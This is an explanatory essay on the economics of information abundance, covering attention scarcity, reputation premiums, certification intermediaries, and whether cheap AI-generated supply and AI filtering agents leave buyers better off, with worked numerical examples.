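# Information abundance and curation as an economic problem: attention, trusted intermediaries and AI filtering

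## Why attention becomes scarce when information is cheap

Information abundance means that people and machines produce far more text, images and claims than anyone can read or check. Economists who study it treat human attention as the scarce resource and ask how people and firms allocate it. Much of this allocation happens through curation, also called filtering, which means choosing, ranking or summarising a few items out of many for someone else. Editors, bookshops, film critics, search engines and AI assistants all do this. They are intermediaries, parties between producers and users that select, certify or recommend. Generative AI can produce a plausible page or picture for almost nothing, which has made it much more important to ask who does this work, how well they do it, and who profits.

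*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The estimates come from running AI-text detectors over 5.1 million pages sampled from a public archive of web crawls. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. AI text is most common on sites that few others link to (27.5% of pages on the least connected domains, compared with 11.6% on the few hundred most central ones). These figures show how quickly producers adopt a cheaper way of producing, but they don't measure quality, and many of the pages people wrote before 2022 were worthless.

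### Simon's argument

Discussions of the subject usually start with "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", a lecture by Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics. He gave it in a series of symposia that Johns Hopkins University and the Brookings Institution held in Washington between September 1969 and May 1970. Greenberger (1971) published the edited record as *Computers, communications, and the public interest*.

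Simon illustrated scarcity with the example of neighbours who bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit. The neighbourhood was soon rich in rabbits and therefore poor in lettuce. Information likewise consumes the attention of the people who receive it, he argued, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (reprinted in Conversable Economist, 2015). Because attention is limited, somebody has to decide which information receives it.

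Simon held that in an information-rich world most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, and he urged his friends to count their reading time when working out what the *New York Times* cost them. If a reader spends forty minutes a day on a newspaper and values an hour at $15, the reading costs $10, several times the cover price. Cheaper writing and printing can lower the cover price, but not the $10. Likewise, a memo that took ten seconds to generate takes up nearly seventeen hours of an organisation's time if a thousand colleagues each spend a minute on it.

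Organisations overlook the limits of attention. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) retells Simon's example of a foreign office whose teletype machines fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry replaced them with much faster line printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the officials, including the foreign minister, could read what the printers produced.

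Simon drew a test for a useful information system from cases like this, whether the system is a computer or a new department. It reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it absorbs more information than it produces, or "if it listens and thinks more than it speaks". *Information and Attention*, a short essay built around extracts from the lecture, gives the two ways he thought a system could do this. The system can receive and store material that other people would otherwise have to take in, or it can filter and transform material so that it takes fewer hours to absorb. He complained that designers usually begin with what the system will supply, and wanted them to start from how much it could safely keep from the rest of the organisation.

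An AI system that reduces forty reports to one page passes this test if the reader doesn't have to open the reports to check the page. The same system fails when a colleague uses it to expand a one-line point into ten pages.

Simon's fellow panellists had reservations. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist, pointed out that attending to something is a whole series of operations: a person has to notice the thing, track it, interpret it, choose a response, carry it out and learn from the result. He also wanted some redundancy among filters, so that one bottleneck could not eliminate something that mattered. Martin Shubik, an economist, remarked that the best information system is not necessarily the one that processes the most data, and that one can easily swindle small shareholders by supplying them with financial details and footnotes they do not understand. (Economists have since formalised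 the choice of how much to find out as rational inattention: someone who finds information costly will sensibly decide on less than all of it.)

### Why quality is hard to see

Shubik's shareholders have the accounts and still cannot tell a sound company from a rotten one. If people could judge quality at a glance, abundance would do little harm, because they could skip the bad items with almost no effort. But readers mostly cannot judge the quality of information until they have spent attention on it.

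In *Advertising as Information* (1974), the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities a buyer can inspect before purchase, such as the style of a dress, from those a buyer can't, such as the taste of a brand of tinned tuna. A product whose quality the buyer learns only after using it is an experience good. Books and news stories are experience goods, and readers have to give them attention before learning whether they deserved it. Nelson thought the buyer's main control over such goods was the decision whether to buy the brand again. That works for tuna, but less well for a book by an unknown author, and hardly at all if the producer can come back the next week under another name. The reader of a false news story may also never find out that it was false.

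Hidden quality can prevent trades that would benefit both sides, as Akerlof (1970) showed with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that owners value a car at exactly its quality, that buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, and that only the owner knows a car's quality. At any price p, owners offer only the cars they value at less than p, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value that average at three-quarters of p, which is less than the price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Something similar can happen when people spend time instead of money, because readers who expect the average page to be poor will give less time to every page, including the good ones.

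Akerlof listed institutions that counteract the lemons problem, including guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences. A merchant who can recognise good cars and vouch for them may earn as much as the whole gap between what buyers would pay and what owners would accept. This is the simplest form of intermediary. His less noticed warning was that such institutions are by nature not small and numerous, so concentrations of power can develop around them, "with ill consequences of their own".

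Producers can also try to prove their own quality with a signal, which is something observable that indicates quality users cannot see directly. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, limited the term to traits the sender can alter, such as education, and showed that a signal is informative only if it costs able people less than it costs others. In his example, an employer cannot distinguish weak workers, who are worth 1, from strong workers, who are worth 2. A unit of education costs a weak worker 1 and a strong worker 1/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Weak workers will get no education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and strong workers will get y* units if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly.

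If a tool halves the cost of a signal for everyone, the employer can still sort workers by requiring twice as much of it. If the tool lowers the weak worker's cost to that of the strong one, no requirement can separate them, because both face the same costs and rewards and make the same choice. So low cost alone does not make a signal useless. A polished cover letter stops helping an employer distinguish good applicants from bad ones once both can produce it at the same low cost.

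Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, thinks that because of language models, readers can no longer judge the quality of written work in general by the effort that went into it. They have to search and check instead. AI tools can find a great many candidates at very little cost per item, but establishing whether one of them is true or any good remains slow and expensive, and in science can mean repeating the experiment.

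### What an attention market sells

Most people leave much of the searching to platforms that charge them nothing. These platforms operate in attention markets, where they gather people's attention, usually with free content, and sell access to it. They acquire consumers' time with bundles of content and advertisements, then sell marketers the chance to deliver messages during that time (Evans, 2017, *The Economics of Attention Markets*). Online platforms compete for attention by investing in the quality of their free services (Chen, 2023). They earn their revenue by auctioning advertisements for each consumer while that person is using the service, and they use data about the person to target the advertisements.

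Offering people content in exchange for their attention to advertisements makes sense in many ways. Advertisers would pay for people's time and many people would sell some, but the two sides could hardly negotiate millions of tiny deals on their own. Evans argues that consumers value the content more than they dislike the advertisements. And when advertisers will pay more to reach an audience, the platform has a reason to spend more on the content that attracts one.

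Readers and advertising-funded platforms can prefer different rankings. Suppose two pages answer a question equally well, one in two minutes with a single advertisement and the other in ten minutes with five. The reader wants the short page on top, but a platform with a fixed income per advertisement earns five times as much from the long one. Competition limits this, since readers who lose eight minutes too often will leave. But with experience goods they discover the loss late, and they need somewhere better to go. Other things equal, an advertising-funded platform earns more when people spend more hours receiving information, whereas Simon's ideal system reduces those hours.

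Audiences also shape what producers make. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) models providers who choose how much effort to put into content and consumers who adjust how selectively they attend to it. Selection for quality depends on the term σ(1 − σ), where σ is the level of attention. The term is largest when σ is one half and falls to zero at either extreme, because an audience that clicks on everything rewards junk as much as good work, and one that clicks on nothing rewards nobody. In this model, more exposure improves content only if people can also tell good from bad. The model is minimal, and testing it will require platform data on what people engage with and what producers then make.

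### Why a filter of fixed skill gets worse

The standard measure of a filter's output is precision, the share of the items it lets through that are good. Precision depends on how well the filter tells good items from bad and, more than most people expect, on the mix of items it receives.

Take a filter that passes 90% of good items and 10% of bad ones, and give it 1,000 items.

| Good items among 1,000 | Share of bad items passed | Good items passed | Bad items passed | Precision |
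|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 50 | 10% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 45 | about 5 | 90% |

The filter is equally skilled in the top two rows, but good items have become rare, so the 10% of bad items that pass now outnumber the 90% of good items that pass. The odds that a passed item is good equal the odds before filtering multiplied by the ratio of the good items' pass rate to the bad items' pass rate. Here that ratio is 9. When half the items are good, the odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, but when 5% are good, they go from 1:19 to 9:19, a probability of about 32%. To get back to 9:1, the ratio has to rise to 171, so a filter that still passes 90% of good items can pass only about 0.5% of bad ones, one-nineteenth of the earlier rate.

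Suppose the supply of good items stays at 500 while the bad ones grow from 500 to 9,500. The same filter now passes 450 good items and 950 bad ones. A reader who used to check 500 items to find 450 good ones must now check 1,400 to find the same 450, and the extra checking takes up the reader's attention, as Simon said it would. A filter of fixed skill becomes less precise as items are added if the new items are worse on average than the old. If the new items are good in the same proportion as the old, precision stays the same and the reader has more to choose from.

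Visokay and colleagues had the same problem with their own detector. The web held almost no AI text before 2022, yet the share of pages the detector flagged from that period was substantially higher than their corrected estimate. Part of the difference comes from how they weighted the sample, and part comes from false positives, which far outnumber correct detections when almost no pages contain AI text. They had to model the detector's error rates separately for different kinds of page before they could trust the trend.

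Readers seldom need everything that passes a fixed bar. If they want only the best ten items, a larger pool can help them, even when the screening is poor. In You's model, a system quickly screens K items, ranks them and carefully checks the top B. The share of checked items that prove informative is at most p + 0.59 × √(JK/B), where p is the share among all the items and J, in bits, measures how much the quick screen reveals about each. Suppose p is 5%, the screen is very weak (J = 0.001) and the reader checks 10 items out of 1,000. Random checking would find an informative item 5% of the time, while screening first raises the maximum to about 24%. With 4,000 items and the same share of informative ones, the maximum rises to 42%.

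However, the result holds only if the screen gives a few items outstanding scores and nobody is trying to fool it. If the scores instead follow a bell curve, the benefit of a bigger pool grows only logarithmically.

Researchers draw four conclusions. Some expect value to move to filters and trusted names, as in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), where goods that rely on human verification or provenance become relatively more expensive as execution gets cheaper. Others expect buyers to benefit, because AI makes filtering cheap too and some of the extra supply is good. A third group thinks cheap production ruins the filters, since producers can use the same tools to imitate whatever the filters reward. Others think the quality of the filtering matters less than who owns it, because whoever filters gains power over both buyers and sellers.

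## The view that value moves to filtering and trusted names

People who expect value to move to filters and trusted names start from complements, which are goods that people use together, such as printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people want more of the other. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, advised students to look for work offering "a scarce, complementary service to something that is getting ubiquitous and cheap", in an interview that Econlib (2008) quotes. Data was getting cheap, so he told them to learn to analyse it. In McKinsey's *Hal Varian on how the Web challenges managers*, an interview from October 2008, he made the same argument about content. He thought it was as valuable as ever, but competition had pushed its price towards zero. Like Simon, he saw attention as the scarce good, and Google had built its business on having people's attention when they searched for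 something.

Suppose that clients buy 100 reports a year and pay 80 to have each one written and 20 to have an expert check it. AI then cuts the cost of writing to nothing, and clients go on spending 10,000 a year on checked reports. If the experts can check only 100 reports a year, they can charge 100 each and collect everything the writers used to earn. But if more people can learn to check at a cost of 20 a report, the price of a checked report falls to 20. Clients then get 500 reports for the same money, and checkers still earn 20 for each. Cheaper writing raises the demand for checking in both cases, but the price of checking rises only where its supply is hard to expand.

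### The filter that printing costs paid for

For centuries publishers did much of this checking, and readers paid for it in the price of the book. Clay Shirky, a writer on the social effects of the internet, explained why in a 2008 talk that he later published as *It's Not Information Overload. It's Filter Failure* (2010). By the 1500s a literate person could already get more books than anyone could read in a lifetime, so overload is not new. But a printer had to pay for a whole edition before selling a copy, and lost the money if nobody wanted the book. Printers therefore chose manuscripts carefully, although running a press does not make a person good at judging them. Records, films and television had similar costs. The internet removed this upfront cost and therefore the reason to filter before publishing.

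Shirky advises people who feel overwhelmed to ask which filter has just broken. When his own spam seemed to have doubled, he measured it and found that it had grown by only about 25%, though one person's inbox is weak evidence. His more useful observation is that every spam filter is temporary, because senders have a strong incentive to get past it and almost no costs. A filter that needs constant adjustment is a service that people must keep spending money or attention on. Shirky was discussing design, though, and did not predict that the owners of new filters would grow rich.

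Economists have made that prediction for AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, starts from the gap that You also describes, between cheap production and slow checking. They point out that people could check the output of the first popular uses of generative AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, in seconds. On longer tasks, checking becomes the bottleneck, and they expect income to go to firms that hold reliable records of what is true, can prove where something came from, or will insure the outcome. For example, if a firm sells AI-drafted tax returns and promises to pay any penalty, its customers are paying mostly for that promise.

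They also expect checkers to become scarcer, because AI takes over the junior tasks that teach people to judge work. But they don't think firms will buy enough checking. A firm that uses unchecked output keeps the savings while other people bear much of the harm, so skipping the check can be profitable. So they expect verification to earn a high price only where somebody has to pay for mistakes.

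Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), instead expects spending to shift towards goods whose value is inseparable from the person who provided them, a part of the economy he calls the relational sector. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) cites experiments in which people paid more for work they believed had taken human effort, even when it looked identical to a machine's. That premium could survive even if everyone could judge quality perfectly. The premium for a trusted name exists because buyers can't judge quality perfectly, so it should shrink wherever quality becomes easy to see.

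### What it takes to keep a seller honest

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that goldsmiths earn more than other workmen of equal skill because customers entrust them with precious metal. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, developed this idea into a condition under which sellers stay honest when no court enforces promises about quality. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived a version of the condition simple enough to calculate.

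Take a seller whose honest work costs H per item and who could pass off a fake that costs L. Buyers pay the same price for both, because they can't tell them apart until after the sale. The honest seller earns a margin m over H in every period. Buyers who receive a fake never pay that seller for quality again. If the interest rate per period is r:

- Staying honest earns m now and m in every later period, which is worth m + m/r today.
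- Cheating earns m + (H − L) now and nothing afterwards.

Honesty is at least as profitable as cheating if m/r is at least H − L, so m must be at least r(H − L). This minimum margin is the reputation premium. With H = 10, L = 2 and r = 0.1, the margin must be at least 0.8, so the lowest price that keeps a seller honest is 10.8. At a price of 10, which only covers an honest seller's costs, cheating is always more profitable. Klein and Leffler call the premium a kind of "protection money" that buyers pay to get what the seller promised.

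If fakes cost nothing to produce, the margin rises only slightly, to 1.0. Cheaper fakes cannot raise it further, since H − L can never exceed H. Slow detection matters far more. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), an earlier version of the same work, covers the case in which buyers need n periods to discover what they bought. The cheat then collects the extra H − L for n periods before losing the margin, so the condition becomes m ≥ ((1 + r)^n − 1)(H − L).

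| Cost of a fake | Periods before buyers find out | Margin an honest seller needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 0 | 5 | 6.1 |

Some fakes take even longer to detect. If buyers notice a fake with probability d in any period, Shapiro's result amounts to replacing r with r/d. If d is 0.1, the margin in the first row rises from 0.8 to 8, and an item that costs 10 to make must sell for 18. An invented quotation in a news story may well be this hard to detect. The premium therefore rises only a little when fakes get cheaper, but it can multiply when they get more convincing.

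These figures assume that a cheat sells no more than an honest seller does, but Klein and Leffler also let the cheat expand. If a cheat can sell k items in the one period before discovery for every item the honest seller would have sold, the required margin is k(H − L) divided by (1 + 1/r − k). In the example, selling five times as much raises the margin from 0.8 to about 6.7, and at eleven times or more, no margin is large enough. Klein and Leffler thought such cases exceptional, because the cost of making one more unit of most products climbs steeply when a firm tries to multiply its output. That is true of washing machines but not of generated text, where the only limit is how many buyers the cheat can reach before the cheating is discovered.

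Klein and Leffler make two other equally important assumptions, that all buyers hear about a cheat at once and that the cheat can't return to the same trade under another name. The premium doesn't restrain a seller who can come back that way.

Buyers may also refuse to pay. A reader willing to spend at most 14 on an honest item will buy it at 10.8, but not at 14.9, the price when detection takes five periods. Shapiro found that as detection gets worse, some buyers switch to lower quality and others leave the market. Honest sellers may therefore make fewer sales at higher margins and earn less in total.

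### Who keeps the premium

In Shapiro's model, the premium only repays the investment a seller makes in building a reputation. A newcomer has to sell honest work at the price of a fake until buyers learn that it is better. With the original numbers, the newcomer spends 10 to make work that sells for 2, then earns 0.8 a period from then on, a 10% return on the 8 it lost. Shapiro concluded that a good reputation need not give a firm market power or keep others out.

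His model describes a settled market, though, and AI changes what an established name is worth. At 10% interest, a margin of 0.8 in every future period is worth 8 today, and a margin of 4.9 is worth about 49. If fakes become harder to detect and buyers keep buying, the established firm gains the difference without having paid for it. A newcomer would then have to lose 8 in each of five periods before earning anything, or 10 in each if fakes cost nothing. A large publisher could finance those losses, but few young journalists could.

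Rivals can't win customers by undercutting a trusted seller. Klein and Leffler point out that informed buyers will distrust anyone who charges less than the price needed to keep sellers honest, because cheating is profitable below it. Firms compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if they cheat, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a long advertising campaign. These investments work like collateral, and competition drives them up until they absorb the whole price premium.

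In their account, productive equipment that a firm could not resell also serves as collateral. Shirky's printer had money tied up in a press and thousands of unsold copies. Someone who publishes at no cost has no such money at risk, so cheap production makes faking easier and also removes one of the old guarantees against it. Readers then have to rely more on the publisher's name.

### Why intermediaries can earn it more cheaply than producers

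A producer who sells rarely needs a higher margin to stay honest, because the punishment for cheating comes later. Shapiro counts infrequent purchase among the things that raise r. Suppose interest is 10% a year and a novelist publishes a book every two years. The interest rate per period is then 21%, and the margin needed on each copy is about 1.7. A publisher that releases a book every week faces a rate of about 0.18% per period and needs a margin of only about 0.015, if readers judge all its books by the last one. Readers don't follow publishers that closely, so the real gap is smaller, but it still gives buyers a reason to rely on whoever sells to them most often.

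Intermediaries also have more reason to learn to judge quality. If it costs 1,000 to learn to tell a good violin from a bad one, a parent buying one violin won't bother, while a dealer who handles 500 spends only 2 on each. Biglaiser's *Middlemen as Experts* (1993) analysed bargaining between sellers who know the quality of their goods and buyers who don't, and showed that adding a middleman can leave people better off in every equilibrium (an outcome where nobody gains by changing behaviour). Biglaiser and Friedman's *Middlemen as Guarantors of Quality* (1994) built on Shapiro's model and found conditions under which goods go through a middleman, even though this may raise selling costs, because middlemen help to keep producers from cutting quality.

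Intermediaries don't entirely remove the buyer's problem. Zhong notes in *Market Structure of Intermediation* that one skilled intermediary can screen for many consumers, but the consumers still have to find a skilled one. A reader choosing among a thousand newsletters that recommend books is hardly better off than one choosing among the books. This favours names that people already know and firms that can extend a name to new products. According to Rasmusen, a firm with a monopoly on one product can use its brand to credibly promise high quality in another market at a lower price than competitive sellers can.

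A more expert middleman doesn't always lead producers to make better products. *Middlemen* (Biglaiser and Li, 2018) studies sellers who choose how much effort to put in and a middleman who sees some evidence of quality before deciding whether to buy. The middleman can improve or worsen the sellers' incentives. Sellers put in the least effort when the middleman sees quality perfectly or when there are many middlemen. Buyers may therefore get excellent filtering of a poorer supply.

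### Certifiers who reveal very little

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) challenges the view that intermediaries make money by filtering well. It models a certifier who can test sellers' goods and decides how much to tell buyers. In some markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality passes a minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

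For example, let quality be spread evenly from 0 to 2, let buyers value an item at its quality, and let sellers have no other use for it. The certifier sells a stamp to anybody who pays, so the stamp shows only that the seller paid. If buyers expect every seller to have one, they assume an unstamped item is of the worst quality and offer 0 for it. Stamped items sell for the average, 1. Each seller will then pay up to 1 for the stamp, so the certifier can take nearly the entire value of the market while buyers learn nothing about quality. If it instead published each item's exact quality, sellers with poor goods would not buy certification, and the certifier could earn at most 0.25 per item in the market, a quarter as much.

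So an intermediary's income doesn't measure how well it filters. The certifier in this example earns money because sellers are afraid to go without its stamp. If some of the goods were worse than worthless, the minimal standard would keep those out, which could be worth a lot in a market full of fakes, but it would not help buyers find the best goods. Intermediaries can also do harm by recommending whoever pays them.

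Lizzeri's answer to this problem is competition, which he showed can lead certifiers to reveal everything. Later work supports him only in part. Fazeli (2019), in *Competition in Certification Markets*, modelled rival credit-rating firms and found that the leader sets a high standard while the follower sets the minimum, so buyers learn something from a seller's choice of certifier. But DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that pass/fail tests are likely to dominate whenever sellers choose what information to provide, and that a higher standard than the market's would benefit society. In their model, a monopoly certifier sets a higher standard but tests fewer goods.

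Lizzeri's model also takes quality as given. In *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, Albano and Lizzeri let producers decide how much to spend on it. Producers would have no reason to make anything good if the certifier revealed nothing, and the monopoly certifier does give buyers some information, though it is noisy.

Real labels fit this pattern fairly well. *Coarse Grades* reports that Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, gives participating firms a pass/fail label and typically keeps the exact results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard for low energy use. Buyers of large appliances can see the exact energy use because the government requires an EnergyGuide label that shows it.

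### What should happen to prices and loyalty

If this view is right, trusted sources should be able to charge more as convincing fakes spread, and their customers should be less likely to leave. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) gives a reason why customers would stay. When people judge quality imperfectly even after using a product, better firms end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. An experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* has tested whether exposure to fakes has this effect.

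Unbranded producers should earn less, because in Shapiro's model sellers without a reputation are paid only what it costs to make the lowest quality, and AI is pushing that cost towards zero. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) predicts that the market will split in two, with AI-assisted content the default for routine communication and highly trusted or bespoke human work selling at premium prices. Honest newcomers do worst, because they pay the costs of premium work but receive the prices of routine content for their first few years.

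Regulators or platforms could narrow that gap by raising the minimum standard. Shapiro showed that this lowers the premium because sellers have less to gain from cheating. If a rule kept out anything that cost less than 6 to make, the margin in the original example would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, but buyers who wanted something cheaper could no longer get it.

Trusted names should also gain much more in news than in decorative images. A buyer can look at a stock photograph before paying for it, and if it suits the purpose, the photographer's name adds little. A reader can't check a report from a distant war even after reading it. If trusted names gain equally in both markets, something other than buyers' inability to judge quality is raising their prices.

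## The view that cheap supply and AI filtering leave buyers better off

Some of the extra works are good, though the reputation argument treats extra supply mainly as a source of fakes. People who expect buyers to gain point out that it is hard to predict which works will be good. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, quote the screenwriter William Goldman's remark that "nobody knows anything" about which films will succeed, and only about one new film in ten does. Record labels and publishers therefore turn down some works that people would have loved, and more of those works come out when releasing them gets cheaper.

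### More attempts, more hits

Aguiar and Waldfogel studied recorded music, where the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008 even though revenue was collapsing. In their model, a label releases a song if it expects the song to earn more than it costs. Suppose the cost falls from $1,000 to $10. If labels always predicted earnings correctly, every additional song would earn between $10 and $1,000, less than any song already on sale, and listeners would gain little. But labels predict badly, so a few songs that were expected to earn $200, and would not have been released at the old cost, turn out to be hits.

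To measure the difference, they estimated demand from 2011 sales of digital tracks in 17 countries, then calculated how much American listeners would have lost without two-thirds of that year's new songs. Losing the two-thirds that proved least popular would have cost listeners about $0.5 million, while losing the two-thirds that looked least promising beforehand would have cost them about $10 million, nearly 20 times as much.

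This ratio hardly changes with the assumptions about demand, but it depends heavily on how well labels can forecast a song's appeal. Aguiar and Waldfogel's own forecast, based on facts such as the label and the artist's earlier sales, explained about a third of the variation in appeal. When they assumed a forecast that explained 43%, the ratio fell from 20 to below 8. The argument is therefore strongest where quality is hardest to predict. The gain from all the extra releases since 2000 is also small, at about $43 million in 2011 in a market worth $7 billion, partly because listeners could still choose among more than two million other songs.

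Listeners benefit from a hit only if they find it. Independent labels and new artists account for a growing share of the best-selling new music, which suggests that many listeners have found their hits.

### When more works make up for worse ones

Digital distribution mostly made it cheaper to release music. Generative AI also changes who can produce a work and how good it is, so the additional works may be worse on average. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), a study of book publishing, uses the logit, a standard model of choice, to show when buyers gain even if they are.

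Each product has an average appeal δ, and each buyer's liking for it differs from that average at random. Buyers choose whatever they like most, or buy nothing. Consumer surplus per person, which is what a buyer was willing to pay minus what they paid, is then proportional to log(1 + Σe^δ). The sum runs over the products, and the 1 stands for buying nothing. Because e^3 is about 20, one product with an appeal of 3 adds as much to the sum as 20 products with an appeal of 0. A few hits can therefore add more to consumer surplus than many ordinary works.

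Suppose that the quality of works follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that AI increases the number of works from 1,000 to 5,000 but lowers their average quality from 0 to −0.5.

| | 1,000 works, average 0 | 5,000 works, average −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average work | 0 | −0.5 |
| 100th best | 1.28 | 1.55 |
| 10th best | 2.33 | 2.38 |
| Best | 3.24 | 3.18 |
| log(1 + Σe^δ) | 7.41 | 8.52 |

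Suppose the number of works grows from 1,000 to 5,000 while average quality falls by 0.5 standard deviations. If quality is normally distributed, the 100th best of the 1,000 is better than 90% of them, or 1.28 standard deviations above the average. The 100th best of the 5,000 is better than 98% of them, which puts it 2.05 above the new average and 1.55 above the old one. A reader who gets through a hundred books a year therefore gains a good deal, although one who wants a single masterpiece gains nothing because the very best work is slightly worse.

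The surplus measure rises by 15%, but it generously assumes that buyers know every product's appeal without spending any time finding out. Every new product adds to the sum, however poor it is, so the formula can never show that bad products do harm. In practice, somebody has to look through five times as many works.

When the pool grows, average quality falls by 0.5 for a buyer who picks at random and rises from 1.75 to 1.92 for a buyer whose filter finds the true top 100. Most filters fall in between. If a filter's scores correlate with true quality at r, the top 100 works by score have an average quality of 1.75r in the small pool and 2.42r − 0.5 in the large one. If r stays the same, the buyer in this example gains from the larger pool only when r is above about 0.75. With r at 0.5, the average falls from 0.88 to 0.71. But if r rises from 0.5 to 0.75 as the pool grows, the average rises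 from 0.88 to 1.32.

### What star ratings did for book buyers

Amazon's customer star ratings are a cheap filter that predates generative AI. Reimers and Waldfogel (2021), in *Digitization and Pre-purchase Information*, compared their effect on book sales with that of newspaper reviews, using the daily sales ranks of more than 10,000 titles in 2018 on Amazon's American, Canadian and British sites. Popular books attract both reviews and high ratings, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect of either. They therefore looked for a jump in sales just after a review appeared, and for stars they compared the same book across countries as its ratings there changed.

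One study found that a review in the *New York Times* raised a book's sales by 55% over the next five days and by 2.8% over the year. A 1% higher star rating raised sales by about 0.6%. The study then estimated what readers would have expected of each book from its publisher, genre and author, and calculated how much better they chose when they also had reviews and ratings. Professional reviews added $3.18 million to American readers' consumer surplus that year, and star ratings added $35.83 million.

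Per book, a professional review was worth about twice as much as a star rating. But only a few percent of new books get a prominent review, while 91% of the editions in the sample had a star rating by the end of the year. The advantage of star ratings came from this wider coverage. Almost all of the gain came from readers switching from worse books to better ones rather than buying more books.

The gain from star ratings is large compared with the gain from professional reviews, but it comes to only about 12 cents per printed book sold on Amazon. The calculation also treats a book's rating as its true quality, so it overstates the value of stars if sellers buy fake ratings. Stars are also worth less when readers know more beforehand. If readers could already predict more than 80% of the variation in ratings, stars would add no more than professional reviews did.

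Reimers and Waldfogel found that the effect of a *New York Times* review on sales had not weakened since 2004, and in 2018 it was more than twice as large as before. These results give no indication that cheap filters displace trusted reviewers.

### A reader that doesn't tire

Star ratings still leave buyers to do the searching. An AI agent, a system that searches, compares or buys on a person's behalf over several steps, could take over that work. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) analyses the economics of such agents. Its title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using a market shape how people organise business. These transaction costs include learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Most of these costs come from the time people spend, and agents could do much of the work for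 very little. An agent can look at all the options and read every review, while a person looks at only a sample.

In the bell curve example, average quality is 0. If each point of quality is worth $10 to a buyer, and judging a work takes five minutes, worth $1.25 at $15 an hour, the buyer does best by looking at five works. The best of five scores 1.16 on average, so the buyer gets $11.63 of value for $6.25 of time, a net gain of $5.38. An agent that judged perfectly and checked 300 works at one cent each would find one that scores 2.88 on average. Even if the agent's scores correlate only 0.5 with quality, its choice is worth $14.39 on average, or $11.39 after the $3 cost of checking.

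If average quality falls by half a point, every buyer loses $5. The buyer who searches alone is left with $0.38, while the buyer with the mediocre agent still has $6.39, more than the unaided buyer had before the drop. A cheap filter can therefore beat a much more accurate one because it examines many more works.

Shahidi and colleagues expect benefits beyond search. An AI agent has no reason to be impatient in a negotiation, and it could avoid contracts that exploit people's mistakes, such as phone plans that don't fit how much they call. If agents steadily buy the better product, producers also get a clearer signal of what people want and have more reason to make it.

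They don't conclude that buyers will gain overall, though, and say the net effects "remain an empirical question". One of their worries is congestion. If job applicants use AI to send 50 tailored applications each instead of 5, an employer that used to receive 50 will receive 500, and reading them at five minutes each will take 42 hours instead of 4. Every applicant has a reason to send more, but the number of jobs stays the same, and the employer may find it harder to pick the right person. Platforms may have to restore some limit on such actions, for example by charging people to post. The infrastructure company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI crawlers for access.

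Sellers will respond too. The internet didn't wipe out price differences between shops, though many economists expected it to. Shahidi and colleagues note that easier search can raise prices when products differ, and that firms may make their prices harder to compare. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car rental market and found that buyers with AI assistants kept about two-thirds of their savings after sellers adapted.

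AI's effect on buyers also depends on whether it lowers search costs or makes each check of a seller more revealing. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models buyers who check sellers before choosing and learn from earlier buyers' experience. In the model, lower search costs always improve long-run learning in the market, and buyers gain. Deeper checks can impair that learning. Suppose an agent rejects a caterer who is busy on the chosen date, and the platform records only that the caterer failed the check. Later customers can't tell whether the problem was the date or the food, and they may abandon a good caterer too early. When sellers set their own prices in the model, deeper checks can also weaken competition and leave buyers worse off.

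### A filter that is good enough and serves the buyer

Buyers gain from cheap supply only if they have a filter that is good enough and works in their interest. Evidence from video games suggests that a good enough filter is hard to build. *The welfare cost of imperfect consumer information* (Reimers, Riedl and Waldfogel, 2025) used data on which of 100 games 50,000 customers of the online shop Steam owned and how long they had played each. Customers who knew in advance how much they would play every game would have gained surplus worth 123% of their actual spending, while spending about half as much. The study's best personalised predictions would have recovered only about 40% of that gain, even if customers had followed them. Predictions based only on how much each customer usually plays would have left people slightly worse off than their own choices did.

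The full gain is probably an overestimate, because the calculation holds prices constant even though sellers lose more than half their revenue. But the calculation does show how much a better filter could be worth, and that much of the buyers' gain would come from sellers, who might then raise prices or make fewer games.

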